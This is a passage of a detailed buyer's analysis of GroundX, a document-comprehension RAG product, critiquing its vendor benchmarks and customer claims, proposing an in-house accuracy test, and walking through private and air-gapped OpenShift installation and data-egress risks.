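With only two errors, grading a single answer differently also changes the score noticeably. One question asked how the Malaysian tax definition of "plant" had changed. The change removed intangible assets from a list of exclusions and added "any asset specified by the Minister". GroundX quoted both versions of the list, but its explanation mentioned only the addition. Warfield marked the answer correct, which seems fair to me if the reader compares the lists. A stricter grader could have marked it wrong,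 which would have made the score 96.7%.

The bigger problem is that Warfield used the simplest setup of each toolkit. He described the test as a comparison of "end user experience" more than of the underlying technology. That comparison is reasonable for a small team that wants a working system quickly. But a bank with its own engineers would choose a better parser and add a reranker before giving up on LangChain, and the test doesn't show how much of the gap would remain.

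EyeLevel also chose the documents and the questions, and it had an obvious reason to publish a test that GroundX won. But Warfield included the telcos question, which LlamaIndex answered correctly, and EyeLevel released the documents, code and results, so a sceptical buyer can rerun the test with current versions of everything. Until somebody does, the result is best treated as evidence about the older versions only.

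### Hiding the answers among more pages

In EyeLevel's other 2024 study, Warfield took the same 92 questions and the 310 pages that answered them, then added unrelated pages to make four collections ranging from 1,000 to 100,000 pages. People graded the answers. At 100,000 pages, GroundX had lost 2% of its accuracy, while the two rivals had lost 10 to 12%. EyeLevel's engineers attributed this result to the absence of vectors in GroundX.

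If those are percentage points, GroundX answered about two fewer questions correctly, and the rivals nine to eleven fewer. A difference of two questions could easily be noise, so the study doesn't establish that GroundX loses accuracy with size. The rivals' losses seem less likely to be noise, but they come from an older generation of software. All three systems wrote their answers with a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, and OpenAI had already released successors to the embedding model the rivals used.

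The systems also weren't searching the same text. EyeLevel estimated that LangChain's high-quality setting would have needed 31 days to parse 100,000 pages, so the engineers used it only for the relevant documents and used a faster, cruder setting for the irrelevant ones. The cruder parsing could have helped LangChain by making the irrelevant pages easier to tell apart from the relevant ones, or hurt it by filling the database with fragments that match almost anything.

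I suspect what kind of pages are added matters more than how many for most organisations. EyeLevel added miscellaneous documents, which are probably easier to rule out than last year's edition of the same report.

There is some independent evidence that a wider search makes results worse. In *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks over large archives, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 46% when it searched a narrower part of the archive. With every document available, it scored 40% if the files were in folders and 38% if they were in one pile. The experiment covered one model on a fairly small set of tasks, but it suggests that keeping the folders might help a little.

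### DocBench, and questions with no answer

EyeLevel's newest test uses questions that other people wrote. They come from DocBench, a public benchmark with 229 documents and 1,102 questions, and an LLM grades the answers by comparing them with reference answers. *GroundX Achieves Superhuman Performance in Document Comprehension on DocBench* (Warfield, 2025) reported that GroundX correctly answered 84.4% of the questions about tables and figures. It scored 52% on questions that the document doesn't answer, where the system is supposed to say so.

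EyeLevel left out some types of question, including those about word counts and those that need the internet, because it considers them outside GroundX's purpose. That seems reasonable, since few people would buy GroundX to count words. But "superhuman" in the title applies only to the kinds of question on which GroundX did well. Each DocBench question also belongs to a particular document, so the benchmark mainly tests reading and is weak evidence of how well GroundX finds one file among thousands.

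In the Deloitte test, GroundX got 60 of 61 questions about tables and figures right, or 98%. A year later, on DocBench, which uses somebody else's documents and questions, it scored 84.4%, 14 points lower. Part of that gap is probably due to bad grading by the LLM, and DocBench may be harder. Still, a buyer whose documents EyeLevel has never seen should probably expect accuracy closer to 84.4% than to 98%.

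Warfield argues that the 52% is mostly due to grading errors. He reviewed the first six unanswerable questions that the grader had marked wrong and concluded that GroundX had failed only one. That count depends on what you consider a failure.

| Question | GroundX's answer | Did it really fail? |
|---|---|---|
| How does Toyota see the role of cars in society? | The document has no information about this | No, the grader made a mistake |
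| Did the Emergencies Act receive royal assent on 21 July 1988? | Yes | Yes, because the answer is true but isn't in the document |
| On which page is the first table? | Page 3 | Yes, because there is no table, as Warfield accepts |
| What is the document's revision date? | Nothing, apart from a stray list number | Arguably |
| What do certain neural networks for finding names in text typically not require? | Extensive hand-made features | Yes, because the answer is true but isn't in the document |
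| On which page is the Brazilian law? | Page 13 | No, the reference answer was wrong |

Warfield excuses the answers about the Emergencies Act and the neural networks because they are factually correct. That would be a good defence for a general chatbot, but not for a system whose selling point is grounded answers, meaning answers that the supplied documents support. Suppose an employee asks whether a customer's home policy covers flooding, and the policy's flood page is missing from the collection. An LLM might well answer that home policies usually exclude floods, which is true, but this customer's policy could cover them.

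It's less clear whether the blank answer was a failure. Warfield reads it as GroundX correctly reporting nothing, but under DocBench's grading instructions an empty answer scores zero, and an employee wouldn't learn much from a blank box either. So at least three of the six were real failures, and four if you count the blank.

If half of all the marked errors were real, the true score on unanswerable questions would be 76%. If one in six were real, as Warfield counted, it would be 92%. Six answers are too few to show which figure is closer. Even if they were a random sample, three real errors out of six would be compatible with a score anywhere from about 61% to 91%, and Warfield took the first six, so they may not be typical.

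He also checked only the answers that the grader had marked wrong, which can only raise the score. Correcting the score properly would also require looking for bad answers that the grader had passed. The same applies to EyeLevel's estimate that GroundX's real accuracy on text, tables and figures is "closer to 90–95%", which is based on similar grading errors and on internal tests.

GroundX may not have directly caused the failures. An LLM wrote the answers, and a stricter instruction to use only the supplied passages might have prevented some of the failures. But a customer's application will also use an LLM, and the customer will have to write that instruction and test whether the model follows it.

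### What the customer results measure

Valantor's press release cites a "leading European airline" that reached "96+%" accuracy with a GroundX assistant for customer-service staff. The airline is almost certainly Air France/KLM, which EyeLevel names in a case study reporting 96.2% accuracy from a three-month trial on policy documents containing tables, decision trees and screenshots.

The trial's one real strength was that the airline's own experts wrote the questions and scored the answers. However, during the trial EyeLevel adjusted the style, formatting and tone of the assistant's answers in response to the experts' feedback, and it reports that this raised the scores. If the final score came from the same questions, it partly measures how well EyeLevel fixed known problems. The adjustments may have had little effect on factual accuracy, but the case study doesn't separate accuracy from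 presentation.

EyeLevel also doesn't give the number of questions, so readers can't tell how precise the accuracy figure is. If the experts marked each answer right or wrong, 25 correct out of 26 would round to 96.2%, with a 95% interval of 81% to 99%. A score of 481 out of 500 would also be 96.2%, but the interval would be 94% to 98%.

The comparison with competitors is also unclear. EyeLevel's page for customer-service software says Microsoft's tools were "stuck at 60% accuracy" on the airline's documents, but the case study gives 60% as the airline's target for its first trial. Both could be true, or EyeLevel may have confused the two figures. A serious buyer could ask to speak to Karin Oskam, a knowledge-management executive at Air France/KLM who is named on EyeLevel's website.

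The pet-care figure measures how much staff time the software saves, not how accurate its answers are. Valantor's press release refers to "autonomous resolution of up to 85% of customer inquiries". The figure comes from AskVet, whose assistant, VERA, can handle 70 to 85% of users' questions without human help, according to EyeLevel. Valantor used only the top of that range and changed "handle" to "resolution". A chatbot can handle a question about a limping dog and still give bad advice. AskVet says the saved staff time has roughly doubled its gross margin to 80%.

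The reported result is also weak evidence about reading complex documents. VERA draws heavily on transcripts of text chats between vets and pet owners, of which the company had more than two million. AskVet launched VERA in February 2023 as a product based on ChatGPT (AskVet, 2023), before EyeLevel's document business appeared in public. AskVet's other material may contain many tables and diagrams, but the reported result doesn't depend on them.

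The 99% claim comes from a utility-bill processor that EyeLevel doesn't name. GroundX extracts 120 fields from each bill, across more than 1,000 formats, with about 99% accuracy, compared with 70 to 75% for the earlier system. EyeLevel doesn't say whether accuracy is measured per field or per bill, which makes a large difference when each bill has 120 fields.

Suppose that each field has a 99% chance of being right, and that errors are independent. The chance that all 120 fields on a bill are right is then

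0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30

so about 70% of bills would contain at least one mistake. The average bill would have 1.2 wrong fields, and 10,000 bills would have 12,000. In practice errors cluster, because a crumpled photo can ruin twenty fields at once, so more than 30% of bills would probably be clean. The average of 1.2 errors stays the same either way.

If 99% is instead the share of bills without any error, each field would have to be right about 99.99% of the time, which would be remarkable. The figure for the old system slightly supports this reading. If 25 to 30% of fields were wrong, every bill would have had more than thirty errors, even after the human corrections that EyeLevel says were included in the figure. It is hard to see how the business could have functioned. But the old figure might have used another measure or covered only a few difficult fields, so I wouldn't put much weight on this.

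A buyer should ask for the number of fully correct bills and the error rate on the fields that matter, such as the amount due. The buyer could also ask how the 99% figure is measured now that the company has removed its human reviewers.

### Benchmarks from outside EyeLevel

None of the outside benchmarks below includes GroundX, but they give some idea of how hard this kind of work is. The most informative is *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026), from Databricks, a company that sells data and AI software. It has 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins, some of them scans of issues from the 1930s. Databricks tested agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, meaning LLMs that can search files, run programs and look things up on the web over many steps. On average, the agents answered 34.1% of the questions correctly.

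That is much lower than GroundX's 98%, but the questions are far harder than asking for Belgium's branch tax rate. One asks for a linear regression on income-tax receipts from 1929 to 1942. Nearly every answer is a number, and the main score allows no margin of error, so 543.1 million counts as wrong when the correct answer is 543 million. The researchers also removed every question that two earlier agents had both answered correctly. Three people who had helped write the questions tried 30 from a set that included easier ones and averaged 34.6%, against 50.0% for the agents. The 34.1% score is therefore a poor forecast for questions about insurance deductibles.

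The useful part is how the scores change when the researchers help the agents. In one condition they replaced the PDFs with text from Databricks' own parser. In another they handed the agent the right pages, so that it didn't have to search. Averaging their results for the three agents gives:

| | Original PDFs | Databricks' parsed text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches all 89,000 pages | 34.1% | 46.6% |
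| Agent receives the right pages | 51.6% | 59.7% |

Databricks advertises an average relative gain of 16.1% from better parsing. Based on the published scores, this appears to be the average gain when the agents already have the right pages, though the abstract puts it straight after the 34.1%, which suggests the same setup. When the agents had to search, the three gains were 12%, 56% and 62%, an average of about 44%. The larger gain makes sense because an agent that can't read a page also can't find it by searching for the words on it.

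Databricks sells the parser, so it has a stake in this result, just as EyeLevel has in its own. In a further experiment, agents using the Databricks parser averaged 50.4%, compared with 38.4% for the open-source Docling and 31.1% for a commercial parser from Unstructured. LangChain used Unstructured's software in EyeLevel's scale study, so two vendors with different products have now found that Unstructured's parsing works poorly for answering questions. That makes EyeLevel's 2024 win more believable but also less impressive, because LangChain was relying on a weak parser.

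Scores have risen since March. OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5 was the first model to pass 50% on the agent test. OpenAI also claims that it made 46% fewer errors than GPT-5.4, which doesn't fit the March paper. GPT-5.4 scored 36.1% in that paper, so removing 46% of its errors would give about 65%. A 46% rise in correct answers would give about 53%, so I suspect someone mislabelled the figure.

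Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2*, from mid-2026, presents 90 new benchmark questions on about 120,000 pages of federal accounts going back to 1793. Four leading models averaged 37.5% in their makers' standard coding agents. The same four averaged 52.8% in Databricks' own agent, which uses its parser, and the best setup reached 60%. A university team won a contest on the benchmark with 63.3%, three more correct answers than Databricks' best setup. Newer models have since come out, so the best current score is probably higher.

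RAG systems do much better on simpler questions. *Assessing RAG System Capabilities on Financial Documents* (2025), by Lithgow-Serrano, Kletz and colleagues at UBS and a Swiss research institute, tested four RAG system designs on more than 600 questions about 46 of the bank's documents. The leading systems scored 0.91 on extracting facts but only 0.44 on questions that combined several documents. All the systems ran with default settings, as EyeLevel's rivals did. This study may be the closest to a regulated company's real use, and UBS wasn't selling any of the systems.

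*ParseBench* (2026) tests parsing alone, using about 2,000 hand-checked pages from fields such as insurance, finance and government. The strongest parsers scored only around 90% on reproducing a page's content faithfully. As with the utility bills, a reader needs to know what unit the percentage counts before judging how bad the other 10% is, but the score is hard to reconcile with a general promise of 99% for any document a customer might upload.

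### Are documents the bottleneck?

Fletcher says in Valantor's press release that enterprise AI "doesn't fail because models lack intelligence". The Databricks results allow a rough check of this claim, which is the technical half of the "data comprehension gap" argument.

Parsed text alone raised the average score by 12.5 points and cut the time per question from 23.6 minutes to 3.9. The choice of model mattered more. With the same PDFs, the agent running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.1% and the one running Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 18.1%, though each company's agent also has its own tools, so the model isn't the only difference. Even when the agents had the right pages in parsed form, they got 40% of the questions wrong. Most of those errors came from rounding too early or using the wrong formula, which no document reader can prevent.

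Model quality and document reading are also harder to separate than Fletcher's statement suggests. Databricks' engineers credited much of GPT-5.5's improvement to better reading of old scans, so here a smarter model fixed the document problem. If this continues, a separate parser will add less accuracy for organisations that can use the newest models, though it may still save them time and money.

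I think Fletcher's claim is most plausible for lookups and least plausible for analysis across many documents. Looking up a deductible, for example, takes hardly any reasoning once the right cell of the right table is found. The claim might also hold better for weaker models like those an isolated network could run, since the agent that did best on raw PDFs gained the least from parsed ones. But three agents are too few to be sure, and a test with the actual local model would be much better evidence.

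### A test on your own documents

A useful test takes a few people perhaps two or three weeks, most of it spent writing good questions. It should run on the setup the organisation intends to use, with the same local models and GroundX's full level of processing. A trial on EyeLevel's managed cloud with a stronger LLM would not measure the accuracy of that setup.

**Choosing the documents.** The test documents should be a random sample of the real collection, weighted roughly by how often staff use each type. People asked to pick "representative" files tend to choose tidy ones. Documents known to be difficult, like the 1970s wiring diagrams, can go in a separate group with its own score. The rest of the collection should be loaded too, including old versions, so that the test includes the near-duplicates present in real use.

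A test should confirm that every page was loaded before anyone asks a question. *AGORA* processed 764,550 PDF pages, and 31,300 of them (4.1%) failed to parse. It excluded those pages, which is sensible for a benchmark, but a company can't leave out 4% of its contracts.

**Writing the questions.** Real questions from staff are best. If there aren't enough, more can be written at the levels Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues used: a single fact, several facts from one document, and facts from several documents, with some questions phrased as a non-expert would ask them. A test of 200 could have 160 of these questions and 40 that the collection can't answer. One or two questions per document is enough, because ten questions about the same badly scanned report will mostly fail together and add little to what one would show.

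Some of the unanswerable questions should closely resemble ones the documents can answer. For example, the table on the imaginary insurer's page 14 has only North, South and a total, so a good question is "How much did we pay in claims in the West in 2025?" Others should be about facts that an LLM is likely to supply from its training but that aren't in the documents, like the date of the Emergencies Act. The system passes only if it responds that the answer isn't in the documents.

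Every answerable question needs a written answer and the page that proves it, and a second person should then answer the question from that page. This is tedious but necessary, because reference answers can be wrong. When financial experts checked the UBS questions, more than 80% of the question-and-answer pairs were correct at most levels, but a fair number were wrong. If 5% of your reference answers are wrong, you can't tell a system that is 95% accurate from a perfect one.

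The vendor should not see these questions. EyeLevel will reasonably want to adjust its system to the documents, as it did for the airline, and it can use a separate set of 50 or 100 questions for that. The main set should be run only once, after the adjustments.

**Scoring the stages.** To trace each wrong answer to its cause, check three things in order for every answerable question:

1. Does the X-Ray record for the right page contain the correct fact, with its unit and any conditions?
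2. Did the search return that record to the LLM?
3. Did the LLM give a correct and complete answer that the passages support?

Each wrong answer is counted against the first stage that failed. Suppose 12 of the 160 facts are wrong in the record, the search misses 10 of the remaining 148, and the LLM gets 6 of the last 138 wrong. That leaves 132 right answers, or 82.5%, even though each stage handled more than 92% of the facts that reached it correctly. In this case, parsing is the largest problem, and a better LLM could recover at most 6 answers unless it also read the page images.

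Databricks' approach is a good check on this. The tester gives the LLM the right page by hand for each question that failed, then counts how many it answers. If the LLM still fails with a clean copy of the page, the money is better spent on the model or the instructions.

People should grade the final answers without knowing which system wrote them. An LLM can do a first pass, but a person should then check a random sample of the answers it passed as well as those it failed. Recording wrong answers and refusals separately also helps, because an assistant that invents ten deductibles in 200 answers may be unusable, while one that says "I can't find this" ten times is annoying.

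**Choosing the number of questions.** For a result near accuracy *p* and a margin of plus or minus *m*, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

With *p* at 0.95 and *m* at 0.03 this gives 203, so about 200 questions are enough for plus or minus 3 points. The margin gets wider as accuracy falls:

| Questions | Margin near 95% | Margin near 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±6 points | ±11 points |
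| 100 | ±4 | ±8 |
| 200 | ±3 | ±6 |
| 500 | ±2 | ±4 |

The margin applies only to the whole set. If a system handles 36 of the 40 unanswerable questions correctly, its true rate could be from 77% to 96%. An organisation that cares most about invented answers should write more than 40 of these questions. The calculation is different for showing that a serious error is very rare. If no such error occurs in 300 questions, one can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

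Comparing two systems takes fewer questions than the table suggests if both answer the same ones. Suppose GroundX gets 188 of 200 right and a cheaper system gets 176. They disagree on 24 questions, with GroundX right on 18 and the cheaper system right on 6. If the systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time, so GroundX is probably better, even though the margins of error around 94% and 88% overlap. The buyer can then decide whether six percentage points are worth the difference in price.

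An extraction test should count fields and whole documents separately, because of the problem with the utility bills. Two hundred bills with 120 fields each give 24,000 fields to check, but the sample is still only 200 bills. If they come from three electricity companies, the results are weak evidence of accuracy on a fourth company's bills.

The questions are worth keeping after the test, because a new version of GroundX or a different local model can change the answers without anyone noticing. Rerunning the same 200 questions takes much less work than writing them did.

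## Installing the system in a private or air-gapped network

GroundX can run in four settings. EyeLevel operates the software only in its managed cloud. In the other three settings, the customer operates it and needs staff who know how.

| Setting | Who runs the machines | Who runs GroundX | What leaves the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EyeLevel's managed cloud | EyeLevel and its cloud provider | EyeLevel | Documents, questions and search results |
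| Customer's cloud | A provider such as Amazon | The customer | Documents go to the cloud provider, but not to EyeLevel |
| On-premises | The customer | The customer | Possibly nothing, but passages leave if the LLM is an outside service |
| Air-gapped | The customer | The customer | Nothing over a network |

"On-premises" is the easiest of these terms to misread because it describes where GroundX runs but not where the LLM runs. An insurer could run GroundX in its own building and still send every retrieved passage to OpenAI. That may be fine under the right contract, but most people wouldn't expect it after hearing that the documents stay in the building. The same ambiguity applies when GroundX runs in the customer's cloud.

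The customer's cloud is probably the easiest place to try a self-run copy, because EyeLevel supplies a script that creates the machines on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. These machines cost money until someone removes them, according to EyeLevel's *GroundX On-Prem on AWS*. Organisations that already have a good search system can install less. EyeLevel's *Choose Your GroundX Path* mentions an ingest-only mode, which processes documents without GroundX's own search.

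### The OpenShift installation, step by step

GroundX is a collection of small programs. EyeLevel counts 18 that run on ordinary processors and three that use GPUs, plus databases and other supporting software. Each program comes as a container image, a package with most of what the program needs. Kubernetes is open-source software that runs such programs across a group of machines, called a cluster, and restarts them when they fail. It runs each program in a unit called a pod. OpenShift is Red Hat's commercial version of Kubernetes, with added security and management tools.

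EyeLevel's OpenShift guide is short, and someone who knows OpenShift should be able to follow it. The steps are:

1. Prepare a cluster with GPU support. It needs Node Feature Discovery, which detects the hardware in each machine, and NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs the drivers and makes the GPUs available to pods.
2. Download EyeLevel's repository and copy the example OpenShift configuration to a file called `operator/env.tfvars`. Terraform, a tool that builds whatever a configuration file describes, reads this file.
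3. Replace the administrator's API key and username with random values, and enter an email address. GroundX's programs use the key to talk to each other.
4. Choose the storage. Many of the pods need disk space that survives a restart, so the file has to name a type of storage that the cluster offers.
5. Label the machines. GroundX sorts its pods into five classes, three of which need GPUs, and a label shows Kubernetes which machines may run each class. One large machine can serve all five.
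6. Run the setup script, `./operator/setup`.
7. Look up the address of the new system and give it, with the API key, to the client software that will load and search documents.

For OpenShift, EyeLevel strongly recommends changing the credentials in step 3, but its AWS guide requires it. This should be required on OpenShift too, because anyone can read the example file's values in its public repository. Changing the database passwords should also be required.

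Steps 4 and 5 can fail silently. The default storage type belongs to an optional Red Hat product, and on a cluster without it the pods would wait for disks. A misspelled label would also leave pods waiting, because Kubernetes would find no machine it is allowed to run them on.

EyeLevel's sample code in step 7 connects over plain HTTP, which would send the administrator's key and the document passages unencrypted across the internal network. HTTPS is therefore worth setting up before loading anything sensitive. Developers also have to set the private system's address in every program. According to an EyeLevel page from early 2025, this address replaces `api.groundx.ai`, the address of the managed cloud. On a network with an internet connection, a script that still used the cloud address would contact EyeLevel, so the firewall should block it.

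The first test document should include a table and a scanned page but nothing sensitive. EyeLevel's *Debugging GroundX On-Prem* lists the pods a document passes through, which can help locate the problem if it gets stuck. The document starts in a pod called `groundx` and later goes through a queue, several pods for layout and OCR, and the pods that write the summaries. If it stops at the summaries, the problem is probably on the machine with the largest GPU.

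### What the Red Hat partnership covers

Valantor's press release calls GroundX "an official Red Hat OpenShift AI quickstart partner" and presents this as validation from industry leaders. A quickstart is a worked example that customers can copy. Red Hat's *Introducing AI quickstarts* says the company develops them with software partners and the open-source community. Its *AI quickstarts* describes them as simple, focused examples for fast deployment, and warns that Red Hat hasn't yet tested them on every supported configuration.

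The partnership is therefore decent evidence that GroundX runs on OpenShift, but not that Red Hat measured GroundX's accuracy or approved it for air-gapped use. A buyer who needs either should ask Red Hat which versions it has tested and which company provides support when a GPU pod won't start.

EyeLevel's *GroundX on Red Hat AI Enterprise* describes a combined system in which Red Hat provides the platform for running models and applications, and GroundX prepares the documents. OpenShift AI, Red Hat's add-on for running AI models on the cluster, is the most useful part for an isolated network because an air-gapped customer has to supply its own LLM. *Build Secure and Accurate RAG for Regulated Industries on OpenShift with GroundX* (Warfield, 2025) describes a setup in which OpenShift AI runs the LLM and provides an address where the customer's application can call it.

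The customer is responsible for building the application. Red Hat notes that LangChain, LangGraph and CrewAI, three popular toolkits for this, are not certified or partner-validated Red Hat products.

### Carrying everything across the gap

EyeLevel advertises that GroundX needs no external dependencies "when running", but step 2 of the installation downloads a repository from GitHub, and step 6 assumes that the cluster can get every container image it needs. For an air-gapped network, someone has to collect the repository and images beforehand and carry them in.

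NVIDIA's instructions for the GPU Operator show how much work this is for a single component. The operator normally uses the internet twice, first to download its own container images and then to download operating-system packages for installing the driver. Without a connection, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. On a machine with internet access, download about a dozen images at fixed versions. The driver image has to match the operating system of the GPU machines as well.
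2. Move the images into the isolated network and load them into a local registry, a server that stores container images for the cluster.
3. Edit the operator's settings so that every image comes from the local registry.
4. Build a local copy of the package collection for the operating system, including the packages for the exact version of the Linux kernel on the GPU machines.
5. Bring in the operator's installation package and run it with the edited settings.

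Step 4 is unnecessary with a precompiled driver, if NVIDIA offers one for the kernel in use. Precompiled drivers are worth some effort to get, because step 4 creates a lasting risk. If an administrator later updates the kernel without providing the matching packages, the driver may not install, and every GPU pod will then stop.

NVIDIA has a separate version of these instructions for OpenShift. Its sample settings mix versions several years apart, so nobody should paste them in unchanged. *Airgapped deployment*, NVIDIA's procedure for another of its products, likewise starts by preparing everything on a connected machine.

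The GPU Operator page also covers networks that reach the internet through a proxy, a server that relays their traffic. A vendor that says it has "air-gapped" customers may be counting some with networks like these. A buyer could ask EyeLevel whether any customer runs GroundX with no route to the internet, even through a proxy, and whether they could talk to that customer.

GroundX has to be handled the same way as the operator. The shipment has to include the images for EyeLevel's software and for MySQL, Redis, OpenSearch, Kafka and MinIO (the databases and other services it relies on), the client software, the plug-ins that Terraform normally downloads on its first run, and the trained weights of every model. EyeLevel doesn't make clear whether its images contain the weights of the layout, summary and ranker models or the pods download them when they first start. The customer should ask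 for a complete list of files, with a checksum for each (a short code that changes if the file does).

The early-2025 setup script installed NVIDIA's operator unless a setting in the configuration file indicated that the cluster already had it, so a customer who has installed the operator by hand should check that setting. EyeLevel's command for installing a monitoring tool downloads a file from GitHub, so the customer also needs local copies of that file and the image it refers to.

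A checked transfer needs at least two people. One downloads the files on the connected side, scans them for malware and records the checksums. The other recalculates the checksums inside the isolated network and loads only the files that match. A moderately sized disk is enough. The default installation sets aside about 190 GB, a mid-sized LLM adds perhaps 30 to 70 GB, and OpenShift's own images take additional space.

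The best way to find missing files is to rehearse the installation on a test cluster with its internet connection blocked. The team can install everything from the disk, load a document, search for it and get an answer, while the firewall records every attempt to connect to the outside. A missing plug-in is easier to fix at this stage than in a secure room, where it could require a new disk and another round of approvals.

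Updates need a scheduled date and a named person responsible for them. EyeLevel applies updates automatically on the managed cloud, but a team running an air-gapped system will learn of a serious flaw in the database software only if someone on a connected network reads the security notices. Transferring updates monthly, and urgent fixes sooner, seems reasonable for most organisations. The team should install each update on the test cluster first, where it can rerun the 200 questions from its accuracy test.

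The team can return an EyeLevel installation to an earlier version, but this restores only the software. If the new version has changed how it stores data, the old one may be unable to read it, so the team also needs a backup from before the update. One advantage of a private installation is that the models change only when the organisation changes them. With a hosted LLM, the same question can get a different answer after the provider replaces the model.

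### What can still reach outside

An air gap exposes outside dependencies immediately, because they fail. On a private network with internet access they work, so GroundX can appear to be self-contained while one of its settings sends pages to another company. Anyone checking an installation should go through at least these:

| Component | What it could send out | Local replacement |
|---|---|---|
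| The model that describes tables and figures, if set to an outside service | Pictures and text from the pages | The model in GroundX's own summary pods, or another local vision-language model |
| OCR, if set to Google's service | Scanned pages | An OCR engine on the cluster |
| The LLM that writes the answers | Questions and retrieved passages | An open-weight model, run for example by OpenShift AI |
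| EyeLevel's hosted agent tools | Documents, questions and search results | The self-run system's own address for tools |
| The agent's model, if hosted | Everything the agent reads | A local agent with an open-weight model |
| Loading documents from web addresses | Requests that reveal which files someone wants | An internal file server |

The first row involves the most data. An outside description model would receive material from the whole collection during loading, including pages that nobody ever asks about, while the answering LLM receives a few passages for each question.

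Warfield lists "single data egress" among GroundX's security features without specifying where the data goes. The phrase may just mean that results leave through one interface, which would be sensible. A security team should still ask about the destination, because in an air-gapped installation it must be inside the network.

### GroundX Studio and the agent harness

Valantor says the "harness capabilities" of GroundX Studio let developers build applications "while remaining inside existing infrastructure environments". The public part is the GroundX Agent Harness, which EyeLevel distributes on GitHub under the GroundX-Studio name. The release doesn't explain where Studio's tools for business users run or which models they use.

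The harness consists mainly of written instructions for AI agents. EyeLevel's *GroundX Agent Harness* describes instructions for tasks such as loading and searching documents, extracting fields, compiling reports with sources, and planning a self-hosted installation. If an employee types, "Load these 40 contracts and list the ones that end this year," an agent without the harness might search before GroundX has finished processing the files. The harness includes instructions for the agent to wait until processing is finished and to check its work.

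The agent also needs a way to operate GroundX. It can write code that calls GroundX directly or use ready-made tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other software. EyeLevel hosts a set of these tools on its own servers. According to EyeLevel's *Install GroundX Agent Harness*, installing the harness in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, or OpenAI's, Codex, automatically adds a connection to EyeLevel's server. The user then only has to sign in or supply a key.

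This default is wrong for anyone running GroundX privately. According to EyeLevel's *Connect Hosted GroundX MCP Tools*, when a user loads a local file, the agent requests an upload address, the user's program sends the file there, and GroundX processes it. In the example, the address belongs to EyeLevel's storage in Amazon's cloud. So if an employee whose company has its own GroundX is signed in to the hosted service and asks an agent to load a contract, the file could go to EyeLevel instead of the company's system.

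Claude Code and Codex can take the API key from a setting called `GROUNDX_API_KEY`. If someone puts the private system's administrator key there and leaves the default connection in place, the tools will probably send that key to EyeLevel's server.

A private installation can have its own MCP address. According to EyeLevel, uploads then use the storage the customer has configured and don't fall back on the hosted service. But signing in to the hosted service doesn't set up sign-in for the private installation, and EyeLevel tells customers to check the local connection and its authentication themselves. EyeLevel's *Verify And Troubleshoot GroundX Agent Harness* describes a tool that shows which address the agent is using, so it is a good tool to run first.

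Even with the correct address, an agent can still send document text outside the network, because the models behind Claude and Codex normally run on servers belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI or a cloud provider. If an agent on a private network with internet access searches a private GroundX and receives five passages from a medical file, it sends those passages to the hosted model, which needs them to generate the next step. In an air-gapped network, the agent can't reach the hosted model and doesn't work. Valantor's statement about remaining inside existing infrastructure is true only if the agent's model also runs inside it.

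Hosted agents can still help with an air-gapped project before any sensitive documents are involved. An engineer could use Claude with the harness on an ordinary laptop to draft the configuration file, then carry it into the secure network. That conversation should not include the real credentials or the network's layout.

Inside the air-gapped network, the organisation needs an agent that works with local models. The harness uses an open format, so its instructions can be copied over as a folder and read by an agent that supports the format. A customer can leave out two of the eight sets of instructions, which cover EyeLevel's branding and marketing.

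*AI Agents for Air-Gapped Industrial Environments* (Lee, 2026) recommends a free AI agent called goose. Lee, an aerospace software engineer, tried several agents and found that Claude Code, Codex and similar products work very well with their makers' models but are often too heavy for the smaller models that isolated sites can run. Goose works with local models, needs no outside login, and lets administrators edit its standing instructions. This helps because agents on isolated networks keep trying to install software from the internet, and Lee's remedy is an instruction telling them that it won't work. The article gives no test scores, and the foundation that published it also manages goose, so the recommendation justifies little more than a trial.

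Many organisations may not need an agent. In *Agent Harnesses That Run Really Good Local AI for GB10 Systems*, a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, one user couldn't get agents to follow an exact process reliably and used them only for experiments. If the task is to extract the same 20 fields from every contract, an ordinary program that calls GroundX is easier to test and audit than an agent.

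### Models that can run inside

Several current open-weight models are small enough for one or two good GPUs. Users in the same discussion were running agents on their own machines with Qwen3.6 27B, Gemma 4 26B, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small 4. In *Agent Harness Research*, Sidhu tested coding agents with three local models: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Some government or defence buyers may bar Chinese models, which would exclude the Qwen models. Gemma comes from Google, Llama from Meta, and Mistral from a French company.

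The number with the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, and it gives a quick estimate of the memory needed:

memory in GB ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Qwen3.6 27B therefore takes about 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter, 27 GB at 8 bits and 14 GB at 4 bits. Fewer bits can make the answers worse. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and this grows with the number of simultaneous users. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each piece of text, which makes it fast, but all 35 billion must fit in memory.

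A model of about 27 billion parameters looks like a sensible starting point. In the Amazon paper by Ak and colleagues, the older Qwen3.5-27B almost matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, but hosted models have improved a lot since then.

GPT-OSS-20B accepts only text. It could answer from GroundX's descriptions but couldn't process an image of the original page, so it would be a poor choice for a customer who wants it to check descriptions of diagrams against the diagrams themselves.

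The organisation should record the exact version and number of bits of whichever model it picks. Sidhu's experiments stop automatically if either differs from the plan. A bank's system could do the same. Otherwise, an administrator could switch to a 4-bit version to save memory, and nobody would know why the answers had got worse.

### How much hardware it needs

EyeLevel's OpenShift guide gives default requirements for each class of pod. Its repository page from early 2025 recommended much more:

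| | Current guide | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory for layout | 8 GB | 16 GB |
| GPU memory for the ranker | 8 GB | 48 GB |
| GPU memory for summaries | 40 GB | 40 GB |
| Total GPU memory | 56 GB | 104 GB |
| Virtual CPUs or CPU cores | 9.7 | 35 |
| Ordinary memory (RAM) | 19.5 GB | 116 GB |
| Disk | about 190 GB | 412 GB |

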